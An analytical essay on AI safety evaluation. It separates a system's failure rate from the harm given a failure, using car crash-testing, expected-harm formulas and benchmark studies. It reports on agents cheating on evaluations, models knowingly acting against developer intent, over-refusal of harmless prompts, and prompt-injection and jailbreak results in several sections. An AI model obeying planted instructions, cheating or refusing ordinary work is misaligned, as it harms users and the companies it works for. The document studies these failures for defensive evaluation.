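# Harm Given a Failure and Failures Avoided as Two Dimensions of AI Safety Evaluation

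## What car safety separates and how it carries over to AI

Car safety has two parts. Crash avoidance covers whatever makes a collision less likely, such as brakes, headlights and electronic stability control. Crashworthiness covers whatever protects people once a collision happens, such as crumple zones, seat belts and airbags. A car can do well on one and badly on the other, and the organisations that rate cars test the two separately.

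The same split applies to artificial intelligence (AI). *Avoidance* is how well a system keeps failures from happening, which evaluators measure as a failure rate under stated conditions. A failure is a specified unwanted event in the system's behaviour, such as breaking a rule, making a damaging error or complying with a harmful request. *Harm given a failure* is the expected damage to people, property, data or institutions once a failure has occurred, though a failure may cause none. Avoidance depends mostly on the model's judgment, while harm given a failure depends on what the system can do, what its operators permit it to do and whether anyone can undo the effect.

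### How a crash test leaves out the driver

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American research organization funded by car insurers. Its *Vehicle ratings* distinguishes crashworthiness, which is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, from crash avoidance and mitigation, which is technology that can prevent a crash or make it less severe.

Rollovers show the difference between preventing a crash and reducing its harm. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, which prevents many rollovers. When a car does roll over, a strong roof keeps enough space around the occupants for belts and side airbags to work. IIHS's *About our tests* credits both stability control and strong roofs with helping to reduce rollover deaths. In a frontal crash, the crumple zone folds and absorbs energy while a stiff cage around the seats holds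 its shape. The occupants are still moving when the car hits the obstacle, and belts and airbags soften their collision with the interior a moment later.

To rate frontal protection, IIHS crashes a car at 40 mph into a barrier faced with aluminium honeycomb. The car strikes the barrier with 40% of its width, on the driver's side. One dummy sits in the driver's seat and a smaller one sits behind it. Sensors record the forces on the dummies, and engineers measure how far the structure has pushed into the cabin. Technicians put greasepaint on the dummies to see what their heads and knees struck.

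The test involves no driver. Engineers make the crash certain, so the rating doesn't reflect how likely a careful or careless driver would be to get into it. The check against real-world data also looks only at what happens once there is a crash. IIHS analysed 14 years of crash data and found that, in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle, drivers of cars rated good in the original version of this test were 46% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor.

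The rating depends on which crash the engineers chose. A heavier car hits the barrier with more energy, so IIHS warns against comparing frontal results across weight classes.

To test avoidance, an engineer drives the car towards a target at 31, 37 and 43 mph while instruments record when the warning sounds and how much the automatic brakes slow the car. More than 77% of the 2026 models that IIHS had tested when it announced its 2026 awards earned an acceptable or good rating. The two dimensions overlap somewhat, because automatic brakes that act too late to prevent a collision still lower the speed of impact, which leaves the structure and restraints less energy to absorb. IIHS gives points for this reduction in speed.

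Official tests began to cover crash avoidance later than crash protection. IIHS began rating crashworthiness in 1995 and front crash prevention in 2013. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gives star ratings for crash protection and rollover resistance. It only recently added pass/fail tests for driver-assistance systems, and the later-release 2026 Tesla Model Y was the first vehicle to pass them.

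### A refund agent with limits and backups

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can act as well as write. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, and works through the example of an invented customer-support agent that answers questions and issues refunds. If that agent could also edit the company's customer database, the example would illustrate most of the problems of this subject.

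Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent has to understand the message, find the order, decide whether the policy allows a refund, enter the right amount and update the right record. These steps all depend on judgment, so an agent with better judgment sends fewer wrong refunds and damages fewer records, much as a more attentive driver has fewer crashes.

Now suppose the agent enters $4,000. If the payment software rejects every refund above $100, no money is sent. A mistake under the limit costs at most $100, and a daily limit caps the total loss if the agent repeats it. If the agent overwrites the address on the wrong account, staff can restore the old one from last night's backup. Like seat belts and airbags, these measures limit the harm from a failure, but they don't make the agent any better at reading email.

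Srivastava calls such a measure a deployment control. It works "outside the model's own judgment" and may restrict the agent's actions, contain the damage, or help somebody notice and stop the harm sooner. Working outside the model matters because if a company instead instructed the agent never to refund more than $100, the agent would have to apply that instruction with the same judgment that has just turned $40 into $4,000. The instruction may make failures rarer, so it belongs to avoidance, but it doesn't limit the harm a failure can do.

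Limits reduce a failure's reach, which engineers also call its blast radius, and backups improve its reversibility. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines blast radius as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. It treats reversibility as the chance that someone detects the damage multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. A backup therefore helps little if nobody notices the wrong address until the last good copy is gone.

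In Srivastava's example, a control prevents harm even when the agent's judgment fails. Attackers plant instructions in a document that the agent retrieves, and in 3 of 20 trials the agent attempts a refund above its limit. The company then adds an independent authorisation check on its own server. The planted instructions still lead the agent to attempt the refund, but none of 60 forced attempts ends in a completed refund. The counts are invented, and even in a real test, 60 trials without a completed refund would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Still, checking only the agent's replies to customers would have missed both the attempted refund and the check that stopped it.

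For this reason Srivastava evaluates a configured system, meaning a model with its prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and place of use. The same model may misread customers equally often in a shop with a $100 limit and a shop with a $100,000 limit, but the second shop could lose far more each time.

### Errors and harmful requests

The refund agent can fail in two ways that call for different protection. It can err on a legitimate task, as it does with the kettle. It can also comply with a harmful request, for example by giving a caller another customer's home address or writing a convincing phishing email for someone using the chat window. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly distinguishes accidents, where nobody intends the harm, from misuse, where people cause it deliberately. It also includes misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. An agent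 that does this while handling an ordinary refund has still failed on a legitimate task.

A refund limit works equally well against an honest mistake and a confidence trick, but it does nothing about a phishing email that the AI writes for a user. Once the text is on the user's screen, the company cannot take it back, and the damage depends on what the user does with it and whether the user could have written it without help. Car ratings have no real counterpart to this, since crash tests don't measure the harm a driver could do by deliberately driving into a crowd.

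### Why evaluators want two measures

A single safety score does not show that greater capability across tasks affects the two kinds of failure differently. More capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, as *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) points out, but they could cause more harm if someone uses them maliciously.

A score that counts the refund agent's errors will improve with each new generation of models, even if nobody has worked on safety, because a more capable model understands more of the emails. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when developers present such gains in capability as progress in safety, and they found that many safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) closely track general capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that, for agents, the strength of this link depends on the metric.

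The improvement is real. A customer who gets the right refund is better off whether safety research or a larger model is responsible. But a buyer who already knows how capable the model is learns little more from the score. The buyer also can't tell from the score what will happen when the agent gets a refund wrong, or what a thief could do with the agent.

Existing tests rarely fill that gap. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of cases a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. In a pass/fail count, a $5 overpayment and a deleted customer database are one failure each. Car testing took the opposite approach and began by measuring the damage from a crash.

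The car comparison has also been used to criticise AI testing in general. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book attacking the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy. Kroll and colleagues argue that a high score describes one component, while safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations around the model. That is a reason to evaluate more than the model, although their proposals extend well beyond limits and backups to matters such as incentives and the authority of safety staff.

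### Choi's argument for crashworthy code

In *Crashworthy Code*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2019) applied the distinction from car safety to software, before companies had language-model agents to deploy. He wrote about software in physical products, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and networked medical devices, and asked when the makers should pay for injuries from software errors.

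Choi argues that software is too complex for any amount of testing to guarantee that a program will never crash, and that a law demanding crashproof code would delay software-driven products without improving the code. American courts faced a similar problem with cars in the late 1960s. Crashes were statistically inevitable, and a carmaker might not be to blame for a particular one, but courts still held carmakers responsible for unsafe designs that injured occupants during a crash. Choi proposes a comparable duty for makers of software-driven products to provide for safer code crashes.

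Fault tolerance makes a code crash safer. This branch of engineering assumes that faults will occur and designs the system to withstand them. For example, a spare component may take over, or the program may return to its last good state. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, quotes Choi as saying that the opportunity lies "between the onset and the end of a code crash event". A court would ask whether the maker had used reasonable fault-tolerance techniques in that interval, without having to decide whether the code as a whole was good enough.

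Choi was concerned with injuries to people, which are a different sort of loss from a misdirected $4,000. The article is also a legal argument, so it doesn't measure how much harm fault tolerance prevents. But evaluators can also use the test it proposes for courts. Nobody can establish that an agent will never make a mistake, but an inspector can check whether a company's backup exists and whether it restores the database.

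### Where the analogy is weak

A crash is a single physical event that everyone present can see, but nothing visible happens when the refund agent writes the wrong address into a customer's record. The company may learn of it weeks later, when a parcel goes astray, or never. Unnoticed failures weaken both measures, because evaluators cannot count them and the damage keeps growing. Human mistakes may stay isolated, but AI errors can "scale silently and systemically" (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Benchmarks*).

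AI failures are also harder to count. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of the same fault. If a thousand copies of the refund agent misread the same clause of the refund policy, an evaluator could count one failure or a thousand, and the harm per failure would be a thousand times higher under the first count.

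Crashworthiness, as IIHS defines it, concerns the vehicle's occupants, and IIHS covers pedestrians in its avoidance tests. The refund agent has no occupants. Its mistakes affect the company and customers who may never have spoken to it, so harm given a failure has to include people outside the system from the start. Agents also have no equivalent of the standard barrier used in crash tests, and the harm from a failure depends on the setting. The workshop report notes that a robot spilling water does less harm in a laboratory than in the house of someone who needs assistance.

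Physics also supports predictions from crash tests. A car that withstands an impact at 100 km/h should withstand a slower one. Stanovsky and colleagues object that no comparable theory supports predictions from an AI model's benchmark results. How far this objection applies depends on whether the test concerns the model's behaviour or a limit that ordinary software enforces.

Finally, some harm involves no failure. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. If the company's refund policy is unfair, an agent that applies it flawlessly will harm customers. Srivastava counts this kind of harm separately, since a failure rate of zero would not reduce it.

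## The expected-harm formula and what counts as a failure

The rate at which a system fails, multiplied by the average damage per failure, gives the harm to expect from using it. Srivastava splits the damage into two parts, because some failures do none, and arrives at three factors:

expected harm = P(F|A) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H,F,A]

P is a probability, E is an average, and the vertical bar means "given". A is the configured system, F is the failure, H is the event that the failure leads to harm once the safeguards have acted, and S is the severity of that harm.

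The formula follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it. For one use of the system, such as a single refund request, the loss is S if F and H both occur and zero otherwise. The average loss is therefore the probability that F and H both occur, multiplied by the average of S in those cases. The probability that both occur is the probability of F multiplied by the probability of H given F. The formula doesn't assume that the factors are independent, because each factor after the first is calculated only over the cases where the earlier events occurred.

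The first factor is the failure rate, which measures avoidance. The other two, multiplied together, are harm given a failure.

Srivastava illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers. An agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of the failures cause harm, and the average severity of those harms is 60 units, so the expected harm is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92 units per session. The company then adds an independent limit check on its server. The agent still fails in 4% of sessions, but only 1% of the failures now cause harm. Average severity rises to 70 units because the few harms that get past the check are the larger ones, but expected harm falls to 0.04 × 0.01 × 70 = 0.028 units per session. Judged by severity alone, the check would appear to have made things worse.

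### The evidence each factor needs

To estimate the failure rate, evaluators run the system on tasks like those it will be used for and count the failures. Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If no failure occurs, 29 trials are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, but 299 are needed for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

To estimate the second factor, harm given a failure, evaluators need failures to study, and a good system produces few. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks would need about 100,000 tasks to produce a hundred failures. Evaluators can instead force failures and record whether harm follows, much as crash laboratories crash cars on purpose. The forced failures have to resemble the ones that occur in use, or the results will describe a different set of failures.

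Severity depends on what happens outside the test: how much money customers lost, how long the outage lasted, and how much of this would have happened without the AI. It also has to be measured in units that can be meaningfully averaged, such as dollars, hours or people affected, rather than rated "minor", "serious" or "severe". For harms that nobody can sensibly price, Srivastava replaces the average with the probability that the harm reaches a stated level.

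The expected-harm formula is an identity, so it needs no validation, but the method built around it does. Srivastava states that nobody has yet tested whether R-BED improves decisions. One of R-BED's seven open hypotheses is that a safeguard's measured effect predicts how well it will contain failures in real operation. If that is false, the formula still holds, but test results would be a poor source of numbers to put into it.

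### An earlier version with stronger assumptions

R-BED builds on a formula from nine months earlier. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives the expected loss as P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H], where A is only the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that harm never occurs without a failure and that the level of automation doesn't change the failure rate.

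Their example is an imaginary lender that processes 1,000 applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and each harm costs $50,000 on average. In a highly automated process, 85% of the failures go through, so the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. When staff review the larger approvals, only 15% go through, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. The failure rate is 3% in both cases because the second assumption requires it.

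R-BED drops both assumptions. It conditions every factor on the whole configured system and calculates separately the harm that occurs without a failure. An experiment supports letting the failure rate vary. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models the same requests for bank transfers with and without a transfer tool. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger one into smaller ones. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With it, the model attempted or made forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. The comparison isn't exact, because giving bad advice and making a bad transfer are different events, but the chat version's failure rate would have been a poor guide to the agent's.

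Srivastava and Sah also apply their formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after it deployed faulty software. They set automation at 0.9, use that figure as the probability that a failure causes harm, and take $500 million as the maximum exposure. From this they infer that the probability of failure was about 0.98. The inference is invalid because $440 million is the loss from one failure, while the formula gives the average loss over all deployments, including those where nothing went wrong. A failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening could have caused the same loss. Evaluators can learn something about the second and third factors from an incident, but to estimate the first, the probability of failure, they also need to know how many deployments went well.

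### A version modelled on bank loans

Banks have long estimated losses on loans by multiplying three numbers: the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank loses in a default, and the amount owed. If a bank lends $1 million to a borrower with a 2% chance of default and expects to recover 60% of the money after a default, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × $1 million, or $8,000.

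*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts this formula to AI agents. The probability of default becomes the probability of a harmful action, the share lost becomes the severity of the harm, and the amount outstanding becomes the agent's reach. Recovery becomes reversibility, which lowers the severity.

The two formulas split expected harm into different factors. R-BED has a separate factor for whether harm follows a failure, while Nagaraj and Lee account for successful repairs by lowering severity. They also treat reach as a separate factor, whereas R-BED includes it in severity. Separating reach is useful to a company deciding what an agent may access, because the company can list the accounts the agent has access to without waiting for an incident.

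A more important difference is that Nagaraj and Lee multiply three overall averages, so their product is only approximate. An attack on an agent can simultaneously make harmful actions more likely, hide them from staff and widen the agent's access. The worst values occur together, so the product of the averages is too low. In their simulation of 500,000 customer sessions, attackers trigger 3% of sessions. Multiplying the averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true average is $1,775. The parameters are illustrative, so the size of the gap means little, but the product will be too low whenever the factors rise together. R-BED's formula avoids this error if evaluators measure severity on the cases where failures have caused harm, because those cases include the attacked sessions in the right proportion.

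Nagaraj and Lee also show how the probability of a harmful action grows with the length of a task. Let h be the probability of a harmful action at any one step, known as the hazard. An agent gets through one step safely with probability 1 − h and through T steps with probability (1 − h)^T, if the hazard is constant and the steps are independent. The probability of at least one harmful action is therefore

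1 − (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.001, the probability that a run goes wrong is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the steps always multiplies this probability by less than two, although they write that it rises "super-linearly" when h is small. If the probability over 100 steps is p, the probability over 200 is 2p − p², because 2p double-counts the runs that go wrong in both halves.

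Growth faster than proportional would require the hazard to rise during a task or with the task's length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard as a possible explanation of why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Later analyses suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the success curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, produces the same shape.

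Zhao then gave two open models short and long versions of the same problems. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for much of the drop. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise found that the hazard accelerates over long runs. Measuring the hazard on short tasks may therefore underestimate it for long ones, and Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion could be right for a reason their formula leaves out. However, these experiments counted ordinary mistakes, and harmful actions may follow a different pattern.

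### When the agent that fails less does more harm

Suppose a shop compares two support agents and rates the damage from each failure on a scale from 0 to 1. Agent X, which can issue only small refunds, fails in 10% of tasks, with a mean severity of 0.25. Agent Y, which can also edit and delete customer records, fails in 4% of tasks, with a mean severity of 0.9. Failures that do no damage count as zero, so mean severity here combines the second and third factors.

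| | Failure rate | Mean severity of a failure | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 10% | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Agent Y | 4% | 0.9 | 0.036 |

The shop should expect Agent Y to do 44% more harm than Agent X, even though X fails 2.5 times as often, because a failure by Y is 3.6 times as severe. The agent that fails less often has the higher expected harm whenever the ratio of severities exceeds the ratio of failure rates. To match X, Y would have to bring its failure rate below 2.8%, though it might be easier to take away its permission to delete records.

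The result depends on the severity scale. If the shop had rated X's typical failure at 0.4, X's expected harm would be 0.040 and Y would be the safer choice, even though the order of the two severity ratings would be the same. This matters for published metrics such as the one in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which multiplies the probability of a violation by severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A comparison based on such weights is reliable only if it holds under other reasonable weights. Measuring harm in dollars or hours of outage largely avoids the problem.

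### Where to place the failure

A failure often has several stages, and evaluators have to choose which one to call F. Aviation regulators face the same choice when they draw a bow-tie diagram, which puts one central event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. *Chapter 14 Annex D*, from Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, calls a measure preventive if it makes the central event less likely, and a recovery control if it eliminates or reduces its consequences.

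The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Top events* uses the example of a car on a busy motorway, with loss of control as the central event. The Authority's *Recovery controls* therefore classes both anti-lock brakes and airbags as recovery controls. Car-safety ratings instead draw the line at the crash, so the same brakes count as avoidance.

The same thing happens with software. Suppose an agent is clearing out old test data and deletes the customer database by mistake. The agent first picks the wrong database, then issues the command to delete it. The server executes the command, and the data is lost for good. Four safeguards could prevent this loss. The agent has instructions to check the database name before acting. Once it issues the command, an employee is asked to confirm it, and the server may refuse it after checking the agent's permissions. If the deletion goes through, staff can try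 to restore a backup.

Suppose the agent makes this bad decision in 100 of 10,000 tasks. Its own check catches 50 of them. Employees reject 25 of the remaining commands and the permission check blocks 15, so the server executes 10. Backups restore the data in 8 cases, and the company loses $50,000 in each of the other 2.

| Event chosen as F | Failure rate | Average loss per failure | Safeguards that count as avoidance | Safeguards that limit harm |
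|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decision | 1% | $1,000 | None | Agent's own check, confirmation prompt, permission check, backup |
| Attempted command | 0.5% | $2,000 | Agent's own check | Confirmation prompt, permission check, backup |
| Executed command | 0.1% | $10,000 | Agent's own check, confirmation prompt, permission check | Backup |
| Lost data | 0.02% | $50,000 | All four | None |

The expected loss is $10 per task in every row, but the split between the two dimensions changes by a factor of 50. A company that counts only lost data can advertise a failure rate of 0.02%, although the agent tries to delete the wrong database 25 times as often. The company can also raise its avoidance score by buying better backups, without improving the agent's judgment.

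Even the total stays the same only if no harm occurs before F. Suppose each of the eight restored deletions still causes a $5,000 outage. The outages add $40,000 to the total loss, but if F is the permanent loss of data, the formula leaves out that $40,000 because none of the eight deletions counts as a failure.

A late stage can also mislead evaluators about the second factor. Srivastava and Sah suggest measuring it as the probability that a failed output is executed, which a company can observe directly. This works if every executed failure causes harm, as they assume. In the deletion example, the server executes 20% of the attempted commands, but only 4% end in permanent loss.

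Evaluators can't always work out how often safeguards will fail together by testing each one alone. Suppose a confirmation prompt misses 10% of bad commands and a permission check misses 20%. If the two fail independently, 2% of bad commands would get past both. But if the same misleading database name fools the employee and the person who wrote the permission rules, as many as 10% could get past both. The UK Civil Aviation Authority warns against simply counting controls for a similar reason. A smoke alarm and a fire extinguisher aren't two independent controls, because nobody is likely to use the extinguisher without first noticing the fire.

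### How published tests place it

Existing AI tests count failures at different stages, and their papers often don't discuss the choice. Many tests study prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. In *ANGLER* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents, the agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in 17.1%. Either number could be reported as the failure rate.

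*Render Before Reading* (2026) uses two tests with different rules for what counts as a successful attack. One requires only that the agent call the tool the attacker wanted. The other, AgentDojo, requires the agent to complete the attacker's exact goal, so a transfer to the wrong account counts as a failed attack. That is a sensible way to measure whether the attacker got what he wanted, but the agent still failed the customer, whose money went to a stranger.

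The kind of failure also affects how far apart the models appear. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) let attackers revise their instructions up to 64 times. When the goal was only to change the agent's answer, attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and 97% against the Chinese model Kimi K2. When the goal was to make the agent change something in an application, they succeeded on 8% and 91%. Kimi K2 failed more than twice as often as Sonnet 5 by the first measure and more than eleven times as often by the second.

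Comparisons between stages are only useful if evaluators count both stages in the same runs. In the bank-transfer experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the cases that required arithmetic when the software blocked such transfers, and completed them in 41% when the software let them through. Because these figures come from different runs, the difference between them must have some cause other than safeguards stopping half of the attempts.

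### Fixing the failure before measuring

Evaluators could settle the question by defining F as the first recorded action by the model that would cause the harm if nothing outside the model intervened. In the deletion example, F is the attempted command. For a harmful request, F is the model's reply before any filter removes it.

This rule has three practical advantages over the alternatives. The agent's attempts appear in logs, whereas a bad decision that the agent corrects may leave no trace. The rule also separates the model's own judgment from prompts to staff, permission checks and backups. Finally, two companies that use the same model on the same tasks can compare failure rates even if one has better safeguards, provided the safeguards don't change how the model behaves.

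Output filters show why a failure has to be defined exactly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) includes a bow-tie diagram for general-purpose AI whose central event is an AI providing information on how to make a bioweapon. It lists output censoring among the barriers that act after the event. But a filter that removes the text before the user sees it prevents that event, so it belongs after the event only if the event is defined as the model generating the text.

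Evaluators should write down F, the unit of use, and how they count repeats before they see any results. They should also record how many failures reach each later stage, so readers who prefer another definition can recalculate the split.

A drawback of the rule is that it counts a blocked command as a failure even though the company lost nothing. An agent that knows a permission check exists may also reasonably try a command to see whether it is allowed, and evaluators would have to decide whether that breaks a rule. But ignoring blocked commands would hide errors that would matter if someone moved the agent to a system without the check.

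### Harm without a failure

The formula gives an expected harm of zero when nothing fails, so it leaves out the harm done by an agent that applies an unfair refund policy without error.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes similar cases on the road. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency operations. In some cases, the car had stopped because it met a situation it couldn't handle safely. Stopping reduced the risk of a crash but left a fire engine stuck behind the car. In another case, a carmaker had to recall a driving system it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. ISO 26262, a widely used standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, traces hazards to malfunctioning behaviour. Neither the stopped robotaxi nor the rolling stop was a malfunction in the usual sense.

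One remedy is to widen the definition of failure, for example by adding "blocks an emergency vehicle". This works for harms that someone has thought of. To account for other harms, Srivastava adds a separate term, the probability that intended behaviour causes harm multiplied by the severity of that harm. Testing whether the system follows its rules can't measure this probability or severity, so the estimates have to come from the people affected, such as the fire department.

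The formula covers only some misuse. If a model writes a phishing email that it should have refused, that counts as a failure. But a fraudster might ask for a polite letter about a delayed parcel, add a false payment link and send it to thousands of people. No sensible rule would have required the model to refuse that request, so F does not occur and the formula excludes the resulting harm.

Srivastava therefore calculates harm from misuse separately, by multiplying the probability that someone attempts it, the probability that the attempt succeeds, and the severity of a success. The probability of an attempt depends on people outside the system, who will try more often once they learn that an attack works. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) replaces this probability with the number of attacks, then subtracts the harm that the same kind of attack would have caused without AI. Under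 this calculation, AI can increase harm by making attacks easier to attempt and therefore more frequent, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed and does no more damage.

Adding these terms gives a fuller total, as long as no loss is counted twice. But the total doesn't show who is harmed. Koopman and Widen imagine a driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject it even though its expected harm is lower. Koopman and Widen propose judging safety by a set of constraints, only one of which is a limit on total risk. A company could likewise forbid its agent to ever disclose a customer's address, whatever the expected harm.

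## Measuring failures avoided, and how far they depend on capability

The argument that a more capable model will fail less often has two premises: a model must recognise that an action would be a failure in order to avoid it, and recognising this takes knowledge and reasoning, which capability benchmarks measure. If the argument is right, a shop could make its refund agent safer just by upgrading to a more capable model.

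The main objection is that a model may recognise that an action would be a failure and take it anyway. Avoiding failures would then also depend on the model's *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do when it has several options. For example, a refund agent may correctly conclude from the policy that no refund is due and still issue one because the customer keeps insisting.

Both possibilities fit into one equation. Suppose a model recognises a potential failure with probability r. It fails with probability q when it doesn't recognise the danger, and with probability p when it does. Then

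failure rate = (1 − r) × q + r × p

Greater capability should raise r. With p and q fixed, raising r lowers the failure rate only if p is smaller than q, and it can't bring the rate below p. For a slip such as typing $4,000 instead of $40, p is close to zero, because an agent that notices the slip has no reason to leave it uncorrected. For cheating or helping a fraudster, p depends on the model's training and instructions. Capability may also raise p and q, since some failures require skill.

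### What the main tests count as a failure

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, so the failure is compliance. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues checked for this with harmless prompts that look dangerous. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of them and o3-mini 30%, while no other model they tested refused more than 15%. Some refusal tests add jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, instead scores how much of each task the agent completes, so an agent that attempts a crime but fails to carry it out counts as safe.

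A rule-violation rate is the share of runs in which an agent breaks a stated constraint. ODCV-Bench is one test that measures it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure in this test as putting a performance target ahead of an ethical, legal or safety constraint.

Resistance to planted instructions is the share of prompt-injection attacks that fail. An agent that produces unusable output can also look safe on this measure. On InjecAgent, a prompt-injection test, Llama 3.1 8B gave usable output in only 116 of 300 cases. Its resistance is 74% if the unusable outputs count as safe and 12% if they count as successful attacks.

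The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to its goal. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any such shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone.

The first premise is false as stated, because a model can avoid failures without recognising them, by refusing everything or by being too confused to carry out an attacker's orders. The premise is more plausible for a system that also has to be useful. For example, a refund agent that must pay valid claims and reject false ones has to tell them apart.

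### Knowledge and behaviour in the 2024 models

The second premise is best supported for ordinary mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail. Agents gave tools the wrong inputs, invented missing details instead of asking for them, and lost track of constraints. On TravelPlanner, a 2024 test that asks for a trip plan meeting many requirements, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and combining them with separate checking programs produced a larger gain, to about 65%.

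Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks closely track capability. They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, language, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. This sum, used as the capability score, captured 71% of the variation in the models' results. A small Qwen model scored −7.56 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

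Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is +1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues express it as a percentage and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

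Several safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model can identify everyday moral considerations, 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversation. Other safety scores got worse as capability rose. The correlation was −66.8% for avoiding sycophancy, which means repeating whatever answer the user prefers, and between −28.4% and −42.8% for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak.

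Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures moral knowledge, while the sycophancy test measures propensity. They also warn against relying on this distinction without calculating each test's correlation with capability. The warning is justified, because a small change to a test can reverse the sign of that correlation. BBQ tests for social bias by asking questions about short passages. Its correlation with capability is −37.3% when the passage leaves the answer open, but 76.8% when the passage settles the answer and the test is closer to reading comprehension.

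How strongly a calibration measure correlates with accuracy also depends on its formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also improves when the model is right more often. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation.

These models are now old. The correlations can't establish that capability caused the differences, because developers who built more capable models may also have trained them differently.

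### The 2026 audit of agent tests

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues audited four safety tests for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

One of the four tests, R-Judge, is directly relevant to recognition. The model reads 571 records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe records labeled unsafe and the share of safe records labeled safe (specificity). Across 20 models, balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU scores at +0.71, which supports the second premise. But specificity alone correlated at only +0.16.

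A likely reason is that specificity also depends on how readily a model flags records as unsafe, so the test partly measures that tendency as well as the ability to recognize unsafe records. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly every unsafe record but cleared only 4% of the harmless ones. The more capable o3-mini cleared 97% of the harmless records but flagged only about 55% of the unsafe ones.

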